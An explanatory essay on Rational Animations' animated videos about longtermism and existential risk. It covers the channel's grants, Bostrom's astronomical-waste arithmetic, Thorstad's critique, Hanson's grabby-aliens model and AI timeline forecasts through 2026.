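# Rational Animations' videos on longtermism, existential risk and humanity's long-term future

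## The channel and the ideas its videos explain

Rational Animations is a YouTube channel that turns essays, academic papers and books into animated explainers. Its subjects include advanced AI, global poverty, common errors of reasoning and the long-term future of humanity. Several of the videos together make the case that the far future could hold vastly more people than have lived so far, that events in this century may decide whether it does, and that people alive now can affect the outcome.

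The channel's head writer, who publishes under the name Writer, started it in February 2021 with their girlfriend. That spring, Writer's *Introducing Rational Animations* described the long-term mission as making high-quality animated videos about rationality and effective altruism for a broad audience, with fundraisers for charities if the channel succeeded. "Rationality" here means the study of how to form accurate beliefs and act on them, and its community centers on the web forum LessWrong. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. People in these two communities wrote most of the texts the channel has since animated.

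The channel began small, and most of its first viewers came from videos of Minecraft circuitry that Writer had posted on the same YouTube account as a teenager. The first three animated videos, which Writer called trials, covered Bitcoin, the halo effect and the planning fallacy. Some early readers worried that a clumsy popular channel could damage effective altruism's reputation, and one pointed out that a bad first message is hard to take back. In response, Writer removed the movement's name from the channel's description and resolved to mention it only where necessary. At least in that early period, a viewer could watch a full argument for caring about the far future without learning which movement it came from.

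### Money and audience

Grants pay for the animation. The first came in April 2021 from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund and covered equipment, a narrator and six months of the animator's salary. The largest known funder is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that shares the videos' outlook and puts much of its money into reducing global catastrophic risks. It recommended two grants totaling $285,000 in November 2021 and added $1,000,000 in May 2023. The stated purpose of the 2021 grants was outreach to enlarge the community of people who want to reduce such risks.

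Two sources give different amounts for the next grant, from February 2024. Good Ventures' *Rational Animations — Video Animation Costs (2024)* (2024) lists €1,370,000, or about $1.5 million, over two years. An older version of the funder's own page, Open Philanthropy's *Rational Animations Video Animation Costs*, lists €2,740,000, exactly twice as much. The smaller figure is probably right, because it fits the total that two outside evaluators reached in 2025 when they added up Open Philanthropy's grants.

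*How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Austin, 2025) examines how much attention each channel gets per dollar. They found that Rational Animations had received $2.785 million from Open Philanthropy and $400,000 from the FTX Future Fund, and added a tenth for donors they had missed. The channel then told them that its grants came to $4,395,132. Abramovitch says it had spent more than all the other channels on the list combined.

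Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment

Audience quality starts at 1 for a random person from the world's population. Fidelity measures how well a minute of video gets an important message across, compared with an average minute from Robert Miles, an early and well-known AI safety YouTuber who narrated Rational Animations' first video on longtermism. Alignment measures how far the evaluator agrees with the message, from −1 to 1. Abramovitch and Austin assumed that viewers watch a third of each Rational Animations video on average.

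The channel came first on total views and eighth on quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Michaël Trazzi, who runs another of the channels, objected that the gap between audience scores of 4 for Rational Animations and 12 for Miles was too wide, since Miles had the advantages of starting first and showing a face on screen. Abramovitch replied that everyone in an informal poll of about 50 people had named Miles first, and that three people credited Miles's videos with their careers in AI safety. The dispute matters little to the channel's rank, which is still eighth without any quality scores because of its high cost. Michael Dickens, another commenter, re-ranked ten channels in three different ways and put it ninth each time, at roughly five views per dollar. With a budget of around $4 million, that implies about 20 million total views.

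None of these numbers is a good measure of influence. Miles said the estimate overstated his funding threefold and left out most of his viewing time, and so understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of more than twelve. The tally also includes every video on a channel, so a minute about aliens counts as much as a minute about AI. It measures only viewing time, and we don't know how many viewers changed their minds or did anything afterwards.

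### The basic terms

*Longtermism* is the view that concern for the long-term future should be a key moral priority of our time. A longtermist health minister, for instance, would count people born in the year 3000 among those who benefit from a plan to prevent pandemics. *Introduction to longtermism* presents it as a family of views, and longtermists disagree about how far the future should outweigh other concerns.

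*Strong longtermism* goes much further. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill define it, roughly, as the claim that in a wide class of decisions the best act is the one with the best effects on the far future. A donor who accepts it would choose pandemic prevention over malaria nets if prevention did more for the far future, even if the nets would save more lives this decade. Someone who treats the far future as one large concern among others can easily accept longtermism but reject the strong version. The 2021 introduction sets out the strong claim, while the August 2022 video defends only the weaker one, so an objection that refutes the strong claim may not apply to the later video.

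An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as an unrecoverable collapse or a lasting tyranny. An *existential risk* is the risk of such a catastrophe. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe and perhaps a tenth of the people in the world, but it was not an existential catastrophe, because civilization carried on. Permanence is the most important part of the definition and the hardest to judge in advance.

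The *expected value* of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of ten lives (0.01 × 1,000), so by this measure it is better than saving nine for certain. If the lives at stake are those of everyone who might ever live, even a tiny reduction in the probability of extinction has a higher expected value than almost anything else a person could do.

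### The texts behind the scripts

Writer planned from the start to adapt other people's articles and credit them. The core of the material on the far future comes from three philosophers, including Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill. Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003) argues that delay in settling space loses a huge amount of value, but that preventing an existential catastrophe matters far more than speed. The 2021 introduction mostly follows this paper. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) makes the general case for longtermism. The channel animated the part which claims that people today can predictably improve the far future.

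Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) is about existential risks and how likely they are. Ord explained its starting point in a 2020 podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, also titled *The Precipice*. *Homo sapiens* has survived about 2,000 centuries of asteroids, eruptions and natural disease, so the natural risk of extinction must be low, and Ord puts it below about one in 1,000 per century. If the risk were one in 100 per century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be 0.99 to the power 2,000, or about two in a billion. At one in 1,000, it would be about 14 percent. There is no such track record for dangers that people have created, which Ord says began with nuclear weapons and have grown since. Ord calls the present period the precipice, after the image of humanity edging along a narrow ledge toward safer ground.

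The July 2022 video has a different source, a series of essays called "The Most Important Century" by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. According to the introduction to Barnett (2022), *The most important century*, Matthew Barnett wrote most of the script, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra contributed several paragraphs, and Karnofsky reviewed the result. Barnett also added material not in Karnofsky's essays. Viewers should therefore be careful about whom to credit with a claim, since a mistake in the video might come from Karnofsky or from the script.

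Review by the original author can catch misquotations, but it is poor at catching weak arguments because the author already believes them. The channel had close ties to its sources in other cases too. Writer received MacAskill's book before publication through the Forethought Foundation, which had asked for a video to accompany the launch. The *RA x ControlAI video* of May 2025 is about the danger of human extinction from AI. Arthur Frost, one of the channel's writers, adapted it with Andrea Miotti from *The Compendium*, and ControlAI, which campaigns for governments to act on that danger, gave extensive feedback. These videos are still explainers, but people who want the audience to be persuaded were involved in making them.

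The table lists the videos that deal mainly with the far future.

| Video | Date | Source text and scriptwriter |
|---|---|---|
| An animated introduction to longtermism | 2021 | Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste", with Greaves and MacAskill's "The Case for Strong Longtermism"; script by Writer |
| Two videos on Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" model | The first on September 22, 2021 | A March 2021 paper by Hanson and three coauthors; script by Writer |
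| "Everything might change forever this century (or we'll go extinct)" | July 2022 | Karnofsky's "The Most Important Century"; script mostly by Barnett |
| "Can we make the future a million years from now go better?" | August 2022 | MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*; script by Writer |
| "How to take over the universe (in three easy steps)" | October 2022 | A paper by Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong |
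| "S-Risks: Fates Worse Than Extinction" | May 2024 | Research on s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale |

The channel has always covered other themes too. Writer's posts from late 2023 and 2024 include videos on ending extreme poverty and on the fall in deaths from diarrhea, alongside several on AI. All four new scripts from May to July 2025 were about AI, including one on how misaligned AI, which pursues aims its makers and users did not intend, could lead to human extinction. By then the channel had grown well beyond one animator. A commenter on the *Rational Animations script writing contest*, which offered a $5,000 prize, mentioned plans to hire a team of nine, and in March 2024 Writer announced that the studio would do paid animation and writing for outside clients.

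### How far a future could reach

Longtermist arguments depend on the future being very large, and the videos about space are meant to show that it could be. *How to take over the universe (in three easy steps)* (October 18, 2022) is a joke tutorial whose narrator promises to reach as many as four billion galaxies with six hours of the Sun's energy, a figure based on Sandberg and Armstrong's paper. The joke supports a serious argument that if settling space takes only a small part of the solar system's resources, the main obstacle to a vast future is surviving long enough to begin.

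The "grabby aliens" videos are about who else might want the same galaxies. Know Your Meme dates the first to September 22, 2021. The economist Robin Hanson starts from the puzzle that humanity seems to have appeared very early in the history of the universe. According to *Robin Hanson's Grabby Aliens model explained*, his reasoning uses a 1983 model by the physicist Brandon Carter, in which life must pass through several unlikely "hard steps" before it produces a civilization. The chance of completing *n* steps by time *t* grows roughly as *t* to the power *n*. With six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64, so most civilizations should appear late, on planets that stay habitable for a very long time.

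Hanson estimates the number of steps from Earth's history. If *n* hard steps all happened within a planet's habitable period, they should on average divide that period into *n* + 1 equal stretches. Earth has about 1.1 billion years left in a habitable period of about 5.4 billion years. Treating the remaining time as a typical stretch gives 3.9 steps. Using the roughly 0.4 billion years that life took to appear gives 12.5. The script uses six.

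How early humanity looks depends heavily on how long planets around other stars stay habitable. With six steps and a limit of 10 billion years, humanity falls within roughly the first tenth of all civilizations that will ever appear. With ten steps and a limit of 10 trillion years, its rank is below 10⁻²⁰. (The narrator mistakenly gives this as one in ten quintillion; it is one in a hundred quintillion.) Nobody knows whether the small, long-lived stars that the second result depends on can support advanced life.

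Hanson's answer to the puzzle is that some civilizations become "grabby", meaning that they spread at a sizable fraction of the speed of light, visibly change the regions they occupy, and last a long time. New civilizations can't arise on planets that grabby ones hold, so any civilization that is still alone must have appeared before grabby civilizations filled most of the universe. This would explain why humanity appeared so early. The model explains why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations only if grabby ones expand at a third of light speed or more. If the model is correct, other civilizations will occupy some of the galaxies in the October 2022 video, and human extinction would not leave the universe empty.

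A reviewer on LessWrong praised the first video as a faithful account of the paper but voted against including its script in the site's collection of the year's best work, because the paper itself seemed deeply flawed. Hanson starts from the claim that it is surprising for humanity to be so early among all civilizations. The reviewer objected that, by the same logic, we should be surprised to be early among all the humans who will ever live. That is the doomsday argument, which concludes that humanity probably does not have a long future. Hanson accepts the first argument but rejects the second, and the reviewer saw no grounds for treating them differently.

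The objection applies to only part of the script. Living things tend to spread into unused territory, and self-replicating probes could cross the galaxy in somewhere between five million and a few hundred million years, which is short compared with the age of the Earth. Those points make expanding civilizations plausible whether or not humanity is early. But the main reason to think that such civilizations are already on their way depends on the model's first step.

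## The 2021 video on how much an early end would cost

The 2021 introduction to longtermism is mostly a calculation of what the world loses if humanity ends early. Robert Miles narrates it, and Writer took the numbers from a seven-page philosophy paper. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts with the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Bostrom takes it to contain about 10 trillion stars and supposes that an average star could support 10 billion people:

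10¹⁰ people per star × 10¹³ stars = 10²³ people

Miles calls this estimate somewhat conservative, since Earth alone has almost 8 billion people. But most stars are smaller and dimmer than the Sun, so Earth is a generous guide to the average star. Bostrom also gives a much larger estimate for minds that run on computers. A star could power about 10⁴² operations per second and a human brain needs about 10¹⁷, which gives 10²⁵ minds per star and 10³⁸ in the supercluster. Writer included such minds in an earlier draft but kept only the biological figure.

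The 10²³ people are all alive at the same time. If each lives for 100 years and the civilization lasts a billion years, the total is 10³⁰ people. In *How big is the cosmic endowment*, Bostrom later put the total at 10⁵⁸ or more, counting simulated lives across the whole reachable universe and assuming no aliens are in the way.

### Delay and risk

Miles says that 100 trillion lives are lost for every second of delay in settling space. Bostrom's figure is "over ten trillion", so the video's is roughly ten times too high. If a population of 10²³ people live 100 years each, a year's delay loses 10²¹ lives. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10¹³ lives per second. The loss would reach 100 trillion only if people in the far future lived for 32 years each. The error doesn't weaken the argument, which depends only on the number being huge.

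Bostrom calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, so reducing risk does more good than speeding up technology, even though speed seems best from the argument so far. If a settled civilization produces the same value every year until some fixed end, such as the stars burning out, starting a year earlier adds one year of value. Raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point adds, on average, 1% of the value of the civilization's whole lifespan, which is 10 million years' worth if it lasts a billion years.

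Neither Bostrom nor Writer spells this out. One viewer had to pause the video and guess that it assumes civilization reaches full size quickly compared with 10 million years and then lasts a billion. Safety still matters more than speed if the future is shorter. If civilization lasts a million years, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth as much as speeding up progress by 10,000 years, which is far more than anybody could gain by funding research. A one-point reduction is comparable to a decade of progress only if civilization lasts about a thousand years.

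The paper's title fits the first half of its argument better than the second. Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost through delay, but according to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers now mostly use it to mean the value lost by never expanding, or by expanding badly.

To explain expected value, Miles multiplies the number of future lives by a 16% probability of human extinction, which the narration attributes to Toby Ord. Ord's one-in-six estimate is for any existential catastrophe, not just extinction, and it covers only this century. When a viewer pointed out the missing time limit, Writer added a clarification to the video's description that still said "extinction". A second viewer caught that, and Writer pasted in the viewer's corrected wording. The narration still contains both errors. The distinction between extinction and existential catastrophe also affects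 the multiplication, because under a lasting tyranny the future people might still exist but have worse lives.

### Room to expand

Miles tells viewers who doubt that humanity could spread so far that the question is a topic for another video. One viewer objected to postponing it, since the whole calculation depends on it. Writer returned to the question in October 2022 with the joke tutorial on taking over the universe.

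The plan, from Armstrong and Sandberg's paper, begins with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet, launch the material into orbit around the Sun and make it into mirrors, which supply power for more mining. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, comes to 3.92 kilograms per square meter, enough for an iron mirror half a millimeter thick. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the collectors are one-third efficient, that a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material, and that it takes five years to turn the material into working collectors. Under these assumptions, taking the planet apart takes 31 years, with most of the mining in the last four.

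Magnetic launchers then fire self-copying probes at every reachable galaxy at once. Each probe builds another swarm of mirrors when it arrives and sends copies to the surrounding stars. If the part that copies itself weighs 30 grams, all the launches together need at most six hours of the Sun's energy output. If it weighs 500 tons, as in a 1980 NASA design, the launches need hundreds of years of that output. Probes travelling at half the speed of light can reach 116 million galaxies, and probes at 99% can reach four billion. The faster probes are more likely to hit dust, so the plan calls for sending 40 to each galaxy instead of two.

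Viewers doubted that anyone could coordinate so many machines, and one objected to the pace. Taking most of Mercury apart within four years would mean removing about 100 tonnes of rock and metal per hour from every square meter of its surface. But Bostrom's argument would still hold if the job took 30,000 years, or if the launches used centuries of sunlight. It does require a machine that can cross the space between galaxies and restart a civilization at the other end, and Armstrong and Sandberg show only that known physics seems to allow one.

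Other civilizations could also limit the space available. Bostrom stopped at one supercluster partly because the larger the region, the more likely somebody else is to reach parts of it first. In the second "grabby aliens" script, Rational Animations uses Robin Hanson's model to estimate this limit. With six hard steps, humanity could expect to take between 10,000 and 100 million galaxies, and would meet another expanding civilization in roughly 100 million to 10 billion years. Even 100 million galaxies is a fortieth of the four billion in the tutorial.

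Humanity's share would still be large enough for the 2021 calculation. Hanson's "galaxies" include small clumps of stars and average about 100 million stars each, so the share would be between 10¹² and 10¹⁶ stars, a range that includes Bostrom's 10¹³. At 10 billion people per star, even 10¹² stars would support 10²² people.

The model gives less reason for optimism about our chance of getting that far. If civilizations that never expand outnumber those that do by 10,000 to one, then without other information, a civilization like ours has a one-in-10,000 chance of expanding. Rational Animations explains that if civilizations expand at near light speed, the ratio must be at least 10,000 to one for us to expect that even one other civilization has ever arisen in the Milky Way. If they expand at a third of light speed, it must be about 400 to one. Finding alien ruins nearby would therefore be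 terrible news about our own prospects. This all depends on the model's disputed first step, that humanity is surprisingly early.

### If the danger never passes

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts Bostrom's way of adding up value but questions whether humanity would last a billion years. In *High risk, low reward*, he points out that many people who think reducing existential risk is astronomically important also think the risk is very high. If it stays high, humanity won't last long whatever we do this century, so there is much less future to save.

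The simplest version of the model comes from Ord. Every century that humanity survives has value *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

With *r* at one in six, this is 5*v*, or five centuries. Surviving the present century for certain would be worth that century plus the five expected after it, or six centuries (*v*/*r*). An action that lowers this century's risk by *f* raises the probability of getting *v*/*r* by *f*, so its value is *f* × *v*/*r*. For one percentage point, this is 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 centuries, or six years at today's level of value.

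The same one-point cut is worth less when the risk is higher, which is the opposite of what most people would expect. If later centuries contain more people with better lives, the cut is worth more, but not enough to support Bostrom's number. The table shows the value of a one-point cut under Thorstad's formulas, starting from a risk of one in six.

| Assumption | Value of the cut, in years at today's level of value |
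|---|---|
| Risk stays at one in six, no growth | 6 |
| Same risk, value grows in step with time | 36 |
| Same risk, value grows with the square of time | About 400 |
| Same risk, value grows with the cube of time | About 6,500 |
| Risk falls to one in 10,000 after this century, no growth | About 10,000 |
| The same fall after ten centuries | About 1,900 |
| The same fall after 50 centuries | About 7 |
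| Risk falls to one in 10 million after this century, no growth | About 10 million |

Settling space in all directions at a steady speed would produce growth with the cube of time. Bostrom imagines far more growth than this, up to 10 trillion times today's population. But at a risk of one in six per century, the chance of surviving even 10,000 years is about one in 80 million. Light takes over 100 million years to cross the supercluster, so unless the risk falls, humanity would almost certainly not survive long enough to fill it.

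The usual reply is that the risk will fall once humanity is past what Ord calls the precipice. Thorstad agrees that this could save the argument if the danger is short and the later risk is very low. How low it must be depends on how much value grows. With no growth, getting back to the figure of 10 million years requires a risk of one in 10 million per century. Ord puts natural risk alone at about one in 10,000 per century, so ending the dangers that people have created would not be enough while everyone lives on one planet. With Bostrom's kind of growth, the risk could be much higher, but humanity would still have to last long enough to spread.

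*High risk, low reward* examines several reasons for expecting such a fall and finds them weak. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser, more patient and more united. Thorstad replies that unity would have a limited effect. If all countries merged into one actor, a country with 5% of the world's people would see its stake in survival multiplied by only 20, and at least two countries already have over 15%. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety because they have more to lose and less need for extra consumption. Thorstad objects that the worst risks come more from new technology than from consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous too. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids from Earth could also send one toward it. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but it probably wouldn't protect against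 engineered diseases or misaligned AI for a long time.

Thorstad deliberately leaves out the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting a single capable authority in charge of managing the risks. This is a large omission, because many of the people Thorstad is answering expect AI either to cause an existential catastrophe or to end the danger. It also seems very overconfident to assume that the risk will stay at one in six for thousands of years. If there is even a 1% chance that it falls to one in 10 million after this century, the one-point cut is worth about 100,000 years on average. Still, Thorstad's model shows that the video's figure of 10 million years depends on a forecast about risk that Miles never mentions.

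### Too many zeros

The same multiplication can be applied to chances far smaller than 1%, but many people stop trusting it there. With 10³⁰ lives at stake, an action with a one-in-10²⁰ chance of saving them all is worth 10 billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people alive today. No one can tell such an action from one that does nothing or makes things slightly worse. Philosophers call it fanaticism when tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs determine a decision like this.

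Miles doesn't make that argument, but some viewers heard something close to it. One, who had discussed longtermism with dozens of people, said that most accepted the reasoning but a few found the string of zeros absurd. This viewer thought that more modest numbers would make the same point without seeming like an attempt to trick the audience. Another said that the zeros piling up on screen without commas made the numbers seem invented.

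Writer was not convinced at first, and asked whether there was any evidence that people reacted badly to longtermism when they met it this way. Writer argued that the channel's audience liked technology and that the worst mistake on YouTube was to be boring. The critic answered that gigantic numbers *are* boring, and that a picture of life in a good future would hold people's attention better. In the same discussion, Writer announced the removal of effective altruism from the channel's description.

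The video could have used a smaller number. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* estimates that the future holds at least 100 trillion lives in expectation, even if humanity never leaves Earth. At that figure, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth around 100,000 lives, which is still a great deal, while lowering it by one in 10²⁰ is worth a negligible millionth of a life. Using the smaller number would therefore preserve most of the case for working on large, plausible risks without relying on probabilities nobody can estimate.

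One viewer defended the video on similar grounds, saying that the probabilities involved might not be tiny. One in six isn't tiny, but what matters to a donor is how much a donation lowers the risk, which is far smaller and much harder to estimate.

### People who already exist

The reasoning so far counts a life that never begins as a loss. One viewer objected to Miles's phrase "lives lost" for this reason, and asked whether we should also mourn the millions of lives lost to vasectomies. On a person-affecting view, an act is better only if it is better for someone who exists or will exist anyway, so creating extra happy people is not in itself a gain. This view leaves nearly all of the 10²³ people out of the calculation, because even small choices now change who meets whom and which children are born, and so almost everyone's existence in the far future depends on what we do.

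Miles says that on this view, reducing existential risk and speeding up technology have "more or less the same" impact, because both raise the chance that people alive today will live to enjoy extremely long and good lives. Bostrom is more careful, arguing that if no one alive now will benefit from the settlement of space, extinction would shorten each of our lives by about 40 years on average. That would be a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease, and preventing it would be one important goal among several. Speed becomes as important as safety only if people alive now have some real chance of living long enough to benefit, a chance Bostrom thinks we shouldn't put below 1%.

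One viewer objected that two equally important goals can still differ enormously in how much a person can do about them, and that Writer had not considered how hard each goal is to advance or how many people already work on it. Companies all over the world spend money on faster technology because it is profitable. Another viewer complained that the script seemed to begin with a view that includes people who will come to exist and then shift to one about people already alive.

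In 2026 Bostrom returned to the trade-off, this time for a single technology. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people who exist now should want AI that far exceeds human abilities. Suppose they have 40 years left on average without it, and that with it medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as

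(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If the technology added only 20 years instead, the limit would be 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching. When waiting makes the technology safer, the best delay in Bostrom's model is usually no more than a few years, because people keep dying in the meantime. The best delay is longest when safety research makes fairly slow but real progress. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is hardly any, waiting adds little safety. If people faced a constant death rate and had 40 years left on average, about one in 40 would die each year, so a year's delay would need to raise the chance of success by about a fortieth to be worthwhile. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is less than 1% of the world's population per year, which suggests that a short delay would need a smaller gain than that.

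A critic used one of Bostrom's footnotes to show what the calculation leaves out. In it, Bostrom allows *x* to stand for the share of the population that dies instead of the chance that everyone does. Killing 97% of people today so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years then comes out slightly ahead, with an average of 42 years per person, though almost everyone would refuse to do it. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing ahead with AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

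In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom declined to argue that the person-affecting view is correct or the one to endorse overall. Bostrom had originally planned to work out the best timing for reducing existential risk as well, with future generations included, but left that for later work that "might never get done".

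## The July 2022 video and where AI ranks among the risks

Bostrom's question about timing matters in practice only if AI that far exceeds human abilities is coming. Rational Animations' *Everything might change forever this century (or we'll go extinct)* (2022) argues that it probably is. The video runs for more than half an hour, most of it on economic history and the cost of computing.

The argument comes from Holden Karnofsky, who summarizes it in *The "most important century" blog post series* on Cold Takes. He argues that technology could eventually produce a civilization that fills the galaxy, and that AI could bring that future much closer than people expect. The right kind of AI, in his view, will more likely than not arrive this century. If so, people alive now have a chance to shape everything that follows.

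### Why growth might speed up

Matthew Barnett's script starts with the pace of change. Isaac Asimov's catalog of inventions and discoveries begins in 4 million BC, but 553 of its 694 pages cover the years since 1500. World population reached one billion in about 1800 and six billion only two centuries later. The economy followed a similar path in Bradford DeLong's reconstruction of the last million years, though Barnett admits the data are speculative.

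People today tend to assume that growth of 2–4% a year will continue. Barnett compares them with Adam Smith, who thought slavery would probably never end, and Thomas Malthus, who expected England's growing population to bring famine. Both based their predictions on the past just as the industrial revolution was breaking the pattern.

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that long-run growth is hyperbolic. In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, while in hyperbolic growth each doubling is quicker than the last. Barnett's example is a pile of gold with one piece at midnight, two at noon, four at 6 p.m., eight at 9 p.m. and 16 at 10:30 p.m. Someone watching at 10:30 might expect 32 pieces by the next midnight, since the last doubling took an hour and a half. But the next doubling takes 45 minutes, the one after that takes half as long again, and infinitely many fit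 in before midnight. After *t* hours the number of pieces is

24/(24 − *t*)

which has no finite value at *t* = 24. The percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the pile.

An economy could behave like this because everyone can use a good idea once somebody has had it. More people have more ideas, which produce more food, which supports more people. In Karnofsky's illustration, a society has eight units of food and eight new ideas, each of which raises the food supply by half. That gives 8 × 1.5⁸, or about 205 units, enough to support 205 people, who then have 205 ideas.

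The loop stopped when extra wealth no longer led to extra children. Karnofsky dates this to a couple of hundred years ago, while Barnett points out that population growth peaked in the 1960s and that economic growth has fallen since. Barnett's date fits the population figures better.

Barnett uses the duplicator from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* to show what could restart the loop. The machine copies a person, including their memories and talents. Raising a new worker normally takes 18 years, but the duplicator could produce another trained rocket engineer at once, and the copies could help design better duplicators. AI that could do human jobs would have the same effect. It could also think faster than people, travel over the internet and improve its own software.

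Barnett mostly discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of tasks humans can. Karnofsky's argument depends only on AI that automates science and technology, which could arrive before AGI.

The historical curve is the weaker half of the case. Barnett warns against extrapolating from recent decades and then extrapolates from a much longer period with much worse data. But the argument about AI doesn't depend on the curve. If AI can do research and people can copy it cheaply, there is good reason to expect faster growth.

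### The dates in 2022 and in 2026

The earliest date in the video is 2047, when a hyperbolic curve that David Roodman fitted to economic history reaches infinity. Barnett tells viewers not to take the year seriously, because resources are finite and the old data are unreliable. The video then cites a 2016 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2061 for machines that outperform human workers at lower cost. A subgroup that got a differently worded question, about when AI would automate all human labor, gave a median of 2136. The 75-year gap between answers to such similar questions suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast.

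Barnett spends longest on a report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could automate research, and when somebody could afford it. Cotra used the human brain as a rough guide to the size of the model, and guessed that current algorithms were about a tenth as efficient. The amount of training was much harder to estimate. It might be as little as the twenty years of experience a person needs, or as much as the hundreds of trillions of lifetimes that evolution took. Cotra spread probability across this range and found roughly even odds that somebody could afford to train such an AI by 2052.

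That date now looks about twenty years too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back from 2026, attributes most of the error to one input. Cotra expected better algorithms to make computing about 30% more effective each year, but the actual gain was about 200%. Her estimate relied mainly on one study of image recognition, where researchers had already made the easy improvements. Cotra had acknowledged that this was the least researched part of the model. Smaller errors added to the gap, and effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold. A trillion-fold increase takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. With the measured rates, an updated version of Cotra's model gives 2030.

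Some forecasters now expect even earlier dates. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

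Their group, the AI Futures Project, has made mistakes in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to 75%. The group's forecast dates also change quickly. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers.

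Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) gave a more cautious forecast in 2026. It puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%. Even this is a substantial chance of reaching something like Cotra's milestone more than two decades before 2052.

The world economy shows no sign of explosive growth yet. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts growth of 3.1% for 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026). The IMF also expects economies to slow in 2027, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). These figures fit what Barnett calls "business as usual". By comparison, a pile of gold that became infinite in 2047 would grow by about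 5% in 2026 and 11% in 2037.

I don't expect that to trouble Karnofsky much, since AI has to automate research before the faster growth begins. It would be much stronger evidence against the argument if AI replaced the best researchers and the economy still grew at 3% several years later.

### What viewers doubted

One viewer, who had put off reading Karnofsky's series because they expected it to be unconvincing, found the video unconvincing. Their main complaint was that although human brains prove that general intelligence is possible, they don't prove that the current method of training larger neural networks will produce it.

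A defender of the video quoted Karnofsky's answer that AI may well need breakthroughs, but that the forecast is too early only if researchers can't make them within several decades. The defender added that a more efficient method would bring AGI sooner. The viewer replied that this holds only if somebody finds the method before the forecast date. The viewer was right about that, but events since 2022 have mostly favored the defender, who had asked why AI that could write 30 lines of code should never manage 10,000. By 2026, Redwood Research was reporting that AI could often complete massive software projects if the results were easy to check. According to Astral Codex Ten, there has been no change of paradigm since Cotra's report, only a bend in the trend around 2024, when developers began giving models more computing time for each answer.

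The same viewer asked how physical limits would affect growth after the first explosion. Karnofsky agrees that such limits exist and uses them to argue that the present is unusual. At 2% a year, the economy would grow by a factor of about 10⁸⁶ in 10,000 years, and the galaxy doesn't contain enough atoms for that. But the economy could still grow enormously before reaching this limit. How fast people can build factories and power plants could limit growth much sooner, and Barnett doesn't discuss this.

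How people and governments would react is a harder problem for the forecasts. Barnett mentions only that strict controls could prevent a population explosion from the duplicator. Governments have since begun to act. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord lists US limits on chip exports to China, a US executive order on AI safety, and a declaration signed by 28 countries and the European Union. None of these stopped the acceleration that METR measured, but a much stronger response could. Lifland and colleagues assume there will be no substantial slowdown, although they urge the industry to make one.

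The viewer also asked what anyone should do differently if this were only the 17th most important century. The defender answered that donors should spend money now instead of investing it for later. The viewer objected that nobody can know how much later centuries will need. The ranking seems to me mostly irrelevant, because a donor needs to know whether money will do more good now or later. The prospect of transformative AI within a few years is a reason to spend soon even if some later century matters more.

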